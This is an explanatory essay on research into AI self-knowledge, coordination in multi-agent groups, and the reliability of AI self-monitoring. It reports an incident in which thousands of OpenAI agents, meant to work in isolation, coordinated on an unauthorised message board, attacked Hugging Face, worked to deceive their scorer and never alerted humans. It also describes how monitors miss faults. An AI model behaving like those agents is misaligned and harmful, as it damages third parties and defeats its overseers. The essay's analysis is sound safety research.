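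If someone changes a model's behaviour, the predictions it makes by simulating itself should change too, but a stored description of itself may go out of date. If the model relies on general knowledge instead, another model with the same knowledge should predict its behaviour equally well. Each simulation covers only one case, so a model would have to simulate many cases to discover a 70 per cent tendency. The limits on self-prediction don't rule out any of these methods, because the model is describing other runs, not the answer it is currently giving.

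### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about answers they had not yet given. A typical question presents a prompt, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asks for the second character of the model's answer. If the model would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The researchers asked about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could just respond to the prompt as usual. The models could not write out any reasoning first.

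Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common reply would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

To test whether a model has privileged access to its own tendencies, researchers trained both the model and others on the same examples of its behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama did, as Llama's accuracy was only 36.6 per cent. More data didn't seem to help much, since in a separate test GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent after about 10,000 examples. But the older GPT-3.5's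 advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

A single run contains part of a disposition. When a model is about to name an animal, its next-token probabilities determine how often it would give each answer if someone repeated the prompt. If it would say "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, the second letter would be "a" 70 per cent of the time. Binder and colleagues trained models only on their most likely answers, yet on an animal task the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7. Training on another model's behaviour reduced the gap only to 21.3. This is what we would expect if the model simulates its answer, because the simulation would also produce the probabilities. However, these probabilities describe the model's behaviour only on that prompt.

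Another experiment tested whether a model predicts its behaviour by simulating it or by recalling stored facts about itself. Binder and colleagues took a GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and changed its behaviour by fine-tuning it (giving it further training) on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. On prompts where its answers had changed, the model's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. If the model had relied on stored facts, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often, so the result supports simulation, although most of the predictions were still wrong.

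Singh and colleagues accept that simulation would give a model privileged access, but they don't think it would show second-order computation, because the model may only be doing what it normally does and then extracting a detail. Binder and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can get the same information by giving it the prompt, which is a more practical problem for monitoring.

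The advantage also disappeared when Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would influence their answers, a case that matters for safety. Llama's predictions about itself were 74.5 per cent accurate, slightly below the 76.5 per cent that GPT-4o achieved when predicting Llama. General knowledge of how such prompts affect models may be enough for this task.

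More recent models may need less training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to separate self-modelling from outside inference, and reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (how they turn inputs into outputs) without explicit training. But the ability did not transfer easily between tasks.

### Describing habits learned from examples

A model can't learn what it does in general by simulating one answer, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models can sometimes describe their general habits. They fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as choosing risky gambles, without describing the habit itself. The models could then describe it with no examples in the prompt. A model trained to write insecure code, for instance, could state that its code was insecure.

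Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated these experiments on open models and looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. Besides risky choices and insecure code, they used a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a particular word without saying it first. They compared a large set of added weights across all layers with a minimal set in one layer, and with a single vector that they added to the activations whatever the prompt was. The table gives the percentage of replies that correctly described the habit:

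| Habit | Weights added to all layers | Minimal weights in one layer | Single vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing risky options | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Writing insecure code | 82 | 85 | 87 |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 72 | 66 | 66 |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 68 | 56 | 61 |

The success of the single vector suggests that pushing a model toward risk may simply make it both choose risky gambles and answer "risk" when asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" As with the model stimulated to say "love", the report could be true without the model representing anything about itself. One could test this by asking the same model what people or other models prefer. If it answers "risk" about everyone, its answer about itself is not evidence of self-knowledge.

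The ability was also specific to each habit. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and a model given a risk vector correctly described insecure code only 18 to 22 per cent of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may adopt a separate persona for each habit rather than develop a unified self-awareness.

### Reporting how much each reason counts

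It is harder to report five numbers correctly than to choose between "risk" and "safety". Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos. Each character had five randomly chosen weights between −100 and 100, and preferred whichever option had the higher score

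$$U = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4 + w_5x_5,$$

where $x_1$ to $x_5$ are the option's attributes on a common scale, such as its ceiling height and size, and $w_1$ to $w_5$ are the weights. The models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models new choices and calculated which weights best explained their decisions. The calculated weights correlated strongly with the intended ones, at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the calculated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

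General knowledge can't explain this, since Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models, which had never seen the choices, and their answers correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because no conversation contained both a choice and a report.

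Training on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. This is close to the highest correlation found in people, about 0.80. The same training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had implanted, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. But the models' choices for these characters came from their ordinary beliefs about what such a person would want, which another model might share. The models could therefore have improved by learning to turn those beliefs into numbers more accurately. Training a second model to guess the same weights, as Binder and colleagues did with predictions, would help settle this.

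Plunkett and colleagues raise a further doubt about the implanted weights. Fine-tuning on the choices may also have taught the models to give matching reports without "looking inward" when they answer. If so, the reports would be stored facts that the models learned at the same time as the preferences.

### Accurate reports can come long after good decisions

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, examined this possibility by looking inside open models. They trained models from the Qwen3 family on the same kind of choices and saved copies along the way, without ever training them on reports. For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, decisions improved long before reports did:

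| Training steps | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between choices and reported weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose almost as well but did not learn to report accurately. Two of them gave reports that were worse than chance, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. But Gemma 4 31B learned to report accurately without the delay, and the early fall in Qwen3-32B's accuracy mostly disappeared when the model could reason before answering. Still, a developer who sees that a model has learned a task well can't assume that it can also describe how it does the task.

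Whether a model reports its preferences accurately may depend on where in the network they are. If a preference enters the activations late, the layers that prepare reports may already have run. Atkinson and colleagues removed the added weights layer by layer and found that the accurate copy of Qwen3-32B relied on layers five or six places earlier than the inaccurate copy did. They then trained Qwen3-14B, which had failed to report accurately, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became much more accurate.

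They also tested whether reports and choices have a shared cause. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each newly added parameter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others. As a further check, they ranked groups of parameters by their importance for one task, switched on only the top groups and tested the model on the other task. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer groups to recover the same share of their normal behaviour.

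This is good evidence that accurate reports in this setting tend to come from the same stored preferences as the models' choices. It is weaker as a general test of honesty. Every accurate model was built on the later copy of Qwen3-32B and every inaccurate one on the earlier copy, so other differences between the copies may explain part of the gap. The scores also overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say the method can distinguish groups of models but not individual ones. A model with an accurate report and a low score might be what they call a "correct confabulator", a model whose report is right for reasons unconnected with its choices.

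### Does the advantage come from being the same model?

In their study of models' sense of grammar, Song and colleagues object that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model simply because the two differ, without introspecting. Binder and colleagues ruled out one such difference, general ability, by having each model in a pair predict the other. But the models they paired, such as GPT-4o and Llama, come from different developers and differ in many other ways. A stricter control would use a second model that closely resembles the one it is predicting.

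*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* includes such an outsider. In one experiment, models learned to describe which kinds of text activate a given direction in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. If a direction responds to "Tokyo", "Paris" and "NYC", a good description is "city names". This is also a fact that no single run shows, since it concerns many different texts. The researchers obtained reference descriptions with existing interpretability tools, and fed each direction into the explaining model as if it were a word. They also tested the trained models on whole activations, which they had not seen in training:

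| Explaining model | Agreement with reference descriptions (out of 100) | Accuracy on whole activations (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |

Llama 3 8B, the previous version of the same model, did about as well as the model itself. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse on whole activations, even after the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Without that training, it scored only 12.6. Success in this task therefore seems to depend on having similar activations, and a model's own activations are the closest match.

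The same study found a larger gap when models predicted the effect of a hint. Qwen3 8B learned to predict whether removing a hint from a multiple-choice question would change its own answer, and to what. It was completely right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B trained to make the same predictions about Qwen. Before training, Qwen was completely right only 8.9 per cent of the time and rarely predicted any change, although the hint changed its answer in about half the cases. This seems to conflict with Binder and colleagues' result on hints and follow-ups, but the models and tasks were different, and here the answer was a single letter, which a model could simulate easily. Llama also comes from a different model family, so this experiment doesn't rule out similarity as the explanation.

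A near-copy of a model should be able to simulate it almost as well as the model simulates itself. This is a serious objection to the claim that the model has information that nobody else could get as easily, but less of an objection to the claim that it simulates itself. In practice, a model's self-report and a report from a closely related model may be equally informative.

### Learning the answer without gaining access

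Training a model to report on itself can also just teach it a fixed answer. A model trained to state that it gives noise a weight of −40 may be right, but it will give the same answer if the weight changes. Plunkett and colleagues ruled out memorised answers by testing the model on characters it had not learned to report about. Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour without retraining its reports, to test whether the reports would change too.

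In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, named after the sense that tells people where their limbs are, Geiping (2026) trained models on answers that change from one input to the next. The main example uses models in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model has to name the expert that a given layer ranked highest for a word such as "cat". One model has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would almost always be wrong.

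Training changes the weights, so it can also change which expert the router picks. An answer recorded in advance may then be out of date, and a model could learn to give it only by guessing from the text. Geiping therefore took the correct answer from the model's activations at each training step. To discourage guessing, the training gave little weight to examples that could be answered correctly from a table of the most common answer for each word.

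The models learned to report the chosen expert and several other quantities, such as the second most likely next word, but not the share of the routing weight that went to the leading expert. When training changed a model's internal choices, its reports mostly matched the new choices rather than the original ones. But when two experts are ranked almost equally, tiny rounding differences sometimes reverse their order, even though the text is identical. In these cases, the models usually named one of the two but picked the right one no more often than chance. This suggests that they had learned to reconstruct the router's decision quite well without reading its exact outcome.

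These reports concern events in a single run, and better access to such events did not improve knowledge of dispositions in general. Geiping found little change after the training in the models' honesty or in how faithfully they explained themselves, though the models claimed human attributes less often and did slightly better on some questions about their own hypothetical behaviour.

### From one-word answers to long tasks

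Nearly all these successes involve short answers. The models that Binder and colleagues trained did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story, or the length of their response. Simulation would explain this failure, because a model may be able to compute one word internally but not several hundred that each depend on the words before.

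An agent that works for hours, using tools and reading the results, should be even harder to simulate. If it could predict each step with 95 per cent accuracy, given the previous ones, its chance of predicting 50 steps in a row would be $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 per cent. Many questions about its conduct, such as whether it will ask for permission before deleting files, are coarse enough that it wouldn't need to get every step right. But the sentiment of a review is coarse too, and the models failed to predict that. The agent could instead write out a trial run and read it, but then anyone else could read it too.

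Stored descriptions of habits don't have this limit on length. A model that has learned to prefer risk might report the preference without simulating anything, and the preference might also affect what it does throughout a long task. The experiments on implanted habits and weights don't test this, because Plunkett and colleagues' models and Atkinson and colleagues' models made each choice with a single letter. A direct test would record an agent's prediction of its own behaviour before a task, then compare it with a log of the agent's actions and with predictions from a closely related model that had read the same instructions.

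## Whether one AI agent can see what its group is doing

Many AI agents now work in groups, so even an agent that could predict its own conduct over a long task might not know what it was helping to bring about. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. It can learn what the group is doing only from its context, the text it can read at that moment: its instructions, what it has written so far, the results of its actions and any messages from other agents.

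Suppose ten agents are each told to shorten a report slightly, and each in turn cuts 5 per cent from the latest version. Every agent follows its instructions, but only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent, of the report remains. An agent that sees only the latest version can't see this total effect. It also can't see how the work is divided, so all ten might trim the introduction while none checks the references. And if other agents reworded the request before it arrived, the agent can't tell how far the group has drifted from the original task.

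### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies groups whose agents know very little about one another. In each round of a guessing game, ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know the others' guesses or the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

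If every agent keeps guessing the midpoint of the remaining range, an obvious strategy, the group usually fails. If the target is 123, for example, the total is too low when all ten agents guess 12 (120) and too high when they all guess 13 (130). The group could win if three agents guessed 13 and seven guessed 12, but no agent can find out whether it should be one of the three.

The feedback accurately describes a system-level property, since the total belongs to the group rather than to any single agent. Each agent can observe this one coarse property because the game's software adds up the guesses and sends everyone the result. The agents don't learn how the total is divided among them.

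### Telling coordination from a sum of individuals

Riedl tested whether groups of AI agents develop coordination that examining each agent separately would not reveal. The tests use mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Learning the result of a fair coin toss, for example, provides one bit.

Consider a smaller game with two agents and a target of 25, in which each agent tosses a coin to choose between 12 and 13:

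| Agent A | Agent B | Total | Target reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 24 | no |
| 12 | 13 | 25 | yes |
| 13 | 12 | 25 | yes |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | no |

If we know only that A chose 13, the chance of success is still one half, and the same is true if we know only B's choice. Each choice alone therefore provides zero bits about success, but together they provide one bit because they determine the outcome. Information that two sources provide only in combination is called synergy. If B copied A instead, either choice alone would reveal whether the total was 24 or 26, and this duplicated information is called redundancy.

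For each pair of agents, Riedl divides up the information that their current guesses provide about a target $T$:

$$I(X_i, X_j; T) = U_i + U_j + R + S$$

Here $X_i$ and $X_j$ are the two agents' guesses, and $T$ is what both agents do in the next round. $U_i$ is the information that only agent $i$ provides, $U_j$ is the information that only agent $j$ provides, $R$ is the redundancy and $S$ is the synergy. In the coin-toss game, if $T$ is whether the pair reaches 25, then $S$ is one bit and the other terms are zero.

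A second test asks whether the group's error $V$, the gap between its total and the target, predicts the next error better than the individual guesses do:

$$S_{\text{macro}} = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

A positive score means the group's error provides more information about the next error than the agents' guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. But the test can miss coordination, because it subtracts the same information once for every guess that contains it. If the group's error and each of the ten guesses provided the same bit about the next error, the score would be $1 - 10 = -9$. Small samples can also produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared the real scores with scores from shuffled data.

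### Asking agents to think about the others

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first explained the game and recommended the midpoint strategy. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

| Prompt | Groups with significant synergy between pairs | Do three agents' guesses predict the group's next error? |
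|---|---|---|
| Game only | 37% | no better than in shuffled data |
| Persona | 44% | no better than in shuffled data |
| Persona and thinking about others | 18% | better than in shuffled data |

Riedl concludes that the third prompt turns a collection of agents into an integrated group. The agents took on more distinct roles, and the group's behaviour became more predictable. But fewer groups showed significant synergy between pairs, and three agents' guesses predicted the next error barely better than the best two did. Riedl attributes the stability to agents aligning with the shared feedback, which is a simpler kind of coordination than "integrated" might suggest.

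The results also depend on the analysis. On the test of the group's error, only about 3.5 per cent of groups were individually significant, when about 5 per cent should be by chance, but Riedl found strong evidence of synergy after combining the groups. Riedl also tested for synergy between pairs with guesses sorted into three levels instead of two. The groups told to think about others failed that test under one correction but were the only ones to pass under another.

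The three prompts did not produce significantly different success rates with GPT-4.1, although three other capable models did better with personas. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both tended to do better. This makes sense in the guessing game, because the agents need to aim for the same total while contributing differently to it.

An agent could reason about the others but couldn't observe them. One agent reasoned that if someone else picked 9 or 10, its own 8 would "help cover the lower part safely". This was a guess about how players tend to behave, which an outsider could also have made. Some agents running on the reasoning model Qwen3 got stuck in endless chains of thought trying to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback. Riedl could measure the coordination only by using every agent's guess from every round, which no agent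 had.

### What agents knew in the July 2026 incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger group. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant them to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

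The investigators could read the agents' chains of thought as well as their messages. Agents that found the board immediately knew that there were others, and one reasoned that there might be hundreds. They knew less about the group's history. The agent that started the main board didn't know that other agents had begun using a different board about five hours earlier. When others joined its own board, it apparently thought they had all discovered messaging independently, and didn't fully realise that it had inspired them.

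One agent became a coordinator and had a better view of the division of labour. It noticed "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others, so the coordinator's influence reached well beyond the agents it addressed. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that came from it. But other agents also gave out work, and the coordinator did not direct most of the attack.

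Many agents had little idea what their joint work would achieve. METR found that they often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and hoped to find something interesting to share. The group also believed that an automatic scorer would check how the agents had obtained their answers, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. METR estimates that most of the activity on the board in the day or so before the attack went into projects meant to deceive this scorer.

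Agents more easily noticed drift from the original task. They often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to. The investigators relied on AI models to find and summarise most of the examples, so it is unclear how common each attitude was.

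### Shared logs and aggregating agents

The board, a shared log, let the agents learn some things that none could have learned alone. Their computing environments sometimes reset without warning, and each agent could directly observe only its own resets. One early explanation was that the environments had run out of memory, but the agents dropped it after they posted their experiences and found resets it couldn't explain. Pooling the evidence also led to mistakes. One agent noticed the interval between two large waves of resets, predicted another after a similar interval and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the wave did not come when predicted.

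The log was also hard to read in full. Within a day of the first message, the main listing had reached 14 megabytes, about as much text as 25 novels. In response, some agents set up separate mailboxes, which made messages easier for their recipients to find but spread the record over more places. Agents could also post under one another's names, and at least one did so by accident, so some began signing their messages.

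A log also omits whatever the agents don't write in it. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* analyses about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by what seems to be a separate group of agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers could read the posts but not the agents' chains of thought, which they say would reveal much more about motives and strategy. An agent reading such a board similarly sees the other agents' posts but not their chains of thought.

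One agent could read the log and summarise it for the others. If each of 1,200 agents read 70,000 items, they would make 84 million readings in total. A single aggregator could read each item once and send out 1,200 copies of a summary. This takes far less reading, but the group then depends on the aggregator's judgement and on its continuing to run. In the Hugging Face attack, the most important coordinators had all stopped by early on 12 July, when many agents' runs ended at once.

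The aggregator's job is easiest when someone has already decided what it should measure. A snapshot can find the total in a set of bank accounts because the computers are programmed to record specific numbers. When the agents caused an outage on 4 July by overloading an internal software service, a simple counter could have tracked their requests to it. To detect duplicated work, an aggregator would have to understand what each agent was doing, and to detect drift it would also need the original instructions.

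In the METR investigation, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits. On their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI estimated covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. They could reconstruct the large joint projects only after OpenAI gave them a nearly complete set of transcripts.

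They had to delegate most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the incident. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. An aggregator built from the same model as the group could have the same weakness.

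An accurate summary may not help a group if all its members respond to it in the same way. The feedback in Riedl's game is always correct, but agents that all lower their guesses after "too high" and raise them after "too low" can keep overshooting. The effect of a public traffic forecast similarly depends on how people react to it.

### What tests of single agents miss

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers were testing AI systems in isolation even though the systems would soon interact. They argued that errors acceptable in one agent can compound in a network, and that a group may develop dangerous capabilities or goals that can't be attributed to any member.

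Riedl's game is a simple example of how one agent's good result can be misleading about a group. An agent playing alone with the midpoint strategy would find any target from 0 to 50 within six guesses. Ten copies of this agent playing together would reach the target only if it were divisible by ten. Nothing is wrong with any of the copies, and no further test of one agent playing alone would reveal the problem.

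Single-agent tests can still detect some of the tendencies that make a group dangerous. A tester could show one agent a simulated message board where its peers propose something outside its task, and see whether it joins in or alerts a human. Such a test might have revealed the willingness to follow peers that METR found. It would be much less likely to show that a coordinator would emerge, or that hundreds of agents would organise themselves around a false belief about their scorer.

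Hammond and colleagues therefore recommend testing groups for dangerous capabilities and running open-ended simulations of how agents interact. These tests are limited because a group's behaviour can change with its size. In preliminary experiments with 3 to 15 agents, Riedl found that each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent, but a trend over that range is weak evidence about a group of 1,200. Hammond and colleagues also call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. Another difficulty is that agents can form a group when developers intend to test them separately, as OpenAI's agents did in the July incident.

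## What a self-monitoring AI can be relied on to catch

The METR investigators couldn't read all the transcripts from the July incident themselves, and the AI agents that read for them made mistakes. Their job would have been easier if each agent had reported its own faults as they happened. Researchers disagree about how reliable such reports would be.

Some researchers regard a model's self-reports as useful evidence. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues write that models that can introspect could tell people about their beliefs, goals and uncertainties, without anyone having to reverse-engineer these. Others would not trust a self-report until someone had checked it from outside. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) warn that self-monitoring may give false assurance when it matters most.

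One can also combine the two by letting a system correct itself and checking its corrections. In *The Lens That Sees Its Flaws* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues for self-correction, comparing the brain to a flawed lens that can understand its own flaws and allow for them. Someone once told him that there would be no nuclear war for 100 years, and gave "pure hope" as the reason for choosing that period. A person who notices hope affecting an estimate can adjust it. Yudkowsky thinks this ability makes the lens "not perfect, but far more powerful". A reader replied that the lens may see only parts of itself, and only some of its flaws.

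A kitchen scale shows how both can be right. If it reads 20 grams with nothing on it, the user can find the error with the scale alone and subtract 20 grams from every reading. If it reads 10 per cent too high, the empty scale still reads zero, and the user needs an object of known weight to find the error.

### Ten thousand runs with 100 faults

The value of an alarm depends on how common faults are, as well as on how good the monitor is. Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times and 100 of the runs contain a fault. For illustration, we can borrow the detection rates that Macar and colleagues measured when they planted concepts in Gemma 3 27B, with and without the direction that makes it refuse requests:

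| | Ordinary model | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if there is a fault | 10.8% | 63.8% |
| Chance of an alarm if there is no fault | 0% | 7.3% |
| Faults caught | about 11 | about 64 |
| False alarms | 0 | about 723 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 100% | 8.1% |
| Chance of a fault if there is no alarm | 0.89% | 0.39% |

Every alarm from the ordinary model is real, so the developer should investigate all 11. But its silence means very little. Before hearing from the monitor, the developer would put the chance of a fault in any given run at 1 per cent. If the monitor stays silent, the chance is

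$$\frac{100 - 10.8}{10{,}000 - 10.8} \approx 0.89\%.$$

The altered model catches far more faults, but more than nine in ten of its roughly 787 alarms are false. It could still be useful for deciding which transcripts to read. Reading the flagged transcripts would uncover 64 faults, compared with about eight in the same number chosen at random.

The ordinary model's true false-alarm rate could be higher than the zero in the first column. A rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about ten false alarms, nearly as many as the real ones. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, a developer would need about 3,000 fault-free runs without an alarm.

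These rates come from planted concepts, and real faults might be much easier or harder to detect. Even among planted concepts, detection rates vary widely. With a stronger injection, Macar and colleagues divided 500 concepts into 242 that the model detected fairly often (66.1 per cent on average) and 258 that it usually missed (8.8 per cent detected on average). An overall average would badly mislead a developer whose model had faults as hard to detect as the second group. A model that writes insecure code out of habit may have nothing unusual in its activations to detect.

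### Final outputs

A self-monitor can check finished work most easily. It may notice a visible mistake, such as a command that deletes the wrong file, but it can't notice a tendency that the work doesn't show, such as the one in the model trained to insert vulnerabilities only when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

Khullar and colleagues tested how well models judge their own work. In one experiment, models wrote patches for software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. When a patch appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message, models rated working patches above failing ones in about 99 per cent of random pairings. When models rated a patch in the same reply in which they had written it, the figure fell to 89 per cent, mainly because they gave failing patches higher ratings.

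Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias appeared when the code was in the model's own part of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written it. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's code there instead, the figure returned to 99 per cent. A developer who tests a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore overestimate how well it will work in use. Giving models more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action.

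Khullar and colleagues point out that developers can easily avoid this problem by moving the work to a new conversation. Only the model in the original conversation can access the activations from when it wrote the code, yet it gave the worse ratings, so whatever privileged access it had did not make up for the bias. The tasks were short, however, and the effect may be different in an agent that has been working for hours.

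A model can still miss its own errors when it checks its answers in a new conversation. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, asked six small models questions about medical images, then had each model check the answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0 per cent of the wrong answers. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own than when it was another model's, although the model wasn't told who had written it. If a model accepted half of the other models' errors, those odds would mean it accepted between about 70 and 90 per cent of its own.

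The models seem to have made the same mistake twice. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer and had the model answer the question again, it gave the same wrong answer or a compatible one 79.0 per cent of the time. Feeding the model's verdicts back to it over five rounds corrected at most 5.9 per cent of the wrong answers in any of the five datasets.

It is less clear whether models also favour their own work because it is theirs. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges gave 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support to models from their own family, and that controlling for quality did not remove the effect. But much of the effect was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge, so familiarity may explain more of it than the text's source does. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares judges with human raters and with unrelated models, also found a preference for related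 models in most cases.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suspected that some judges choose their own wrong answers because they can't solve the problem and are guessing. They measured how often a judge chose its own wrong answer and subtracted how often it chose another model's wrong answer to the same question. With this control, about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

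A developer has to worry about both explanations, because either one leads a self-monitor to accept errors. The remedies differ, though. Disguising who wrote an answer might reduce favouritism, but it won't help a monitor that lacks the information needed to identify the right answer.

### Stated confidence

A self-monitor could give a probability instead of a yes or no. The probabilities should be calibrated, so that about 80 per cent of the outputs it rates 80 per cent likely to be correct are correct. But calibration isn't enough. If 1 per cent of runs contain a fault, a monitor that gives every run a 1 per cent chance of containing one is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which runs to check.

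The monitor must also give faulty runs a higher probability of failure than sound ones, and models got worse at this when they rated patches they had just written. If a monitor's ratings are uniformly too generous, a developer can compare them with known outcomes and adjust them. But if the ratings of failing patches rise more than those of working ones, the two groups overlap, and no adjustment to the scale can separate them. An adjustment based on other models' work would also be wrong for the model's own.

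A model's stated confidence may not be the best evidence of its actual confidence. Roytburg and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers obtained reasonably well-calibrated estimates from models' activations. This fits Ferrara's finding that a model's confidence can reflect a change to its activations even when its answer does not.

### Written reasoning

A chain of thought can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. In the July incident, the agents' reasoning showed that many of them knew the attack was outside their task. A monitor that read only their commands would have had to guess this. But written reasoning can leave out what influenced an answer, as the experiments with hints showed. A self-monitor has no advantage over an outside monitor here, since anyone with the transcript can read the reasoning.

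Developers also can't assume that this evidence will remain as good as it is now. Gizmodo notes that in 2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper calling chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to watch AI agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

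Future model designs could make this more urgent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra uses looped Transformers, in which activations can pass through the same layers more than once. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

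### Activations and long-run tendencies

Activations contain information that is missing from the text, which might give a self-monitor an advantage. So far, though, models have often made poor use of this information in their reports. In Ferrara's tests, simple classifiers that read the activations recognised altered runs far better than the models did.

Unlike a classifier, which has to learn from known examples, a model might in principle report a fault that nobody had anticipated. This is perhaps the best argument for self-reports, but the evidence for it is weak, because Claude Opus 4.1 rarely showed awareness of an injected concept when Lindsey asked only a general question. Macar and colleagues also found that the ability depends on the conversation's format. Their models falsely reported detections when the question was part of a story or a dialogue between named characters.

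A fault can also damage a model's report on itself. A strong injection made models ramble or write nonsense, and a subtler change might affect a model's judgement of its own work without making the text look odd. A self-monitor that shares components with the process it watches can therefore fail at the same time as that process.

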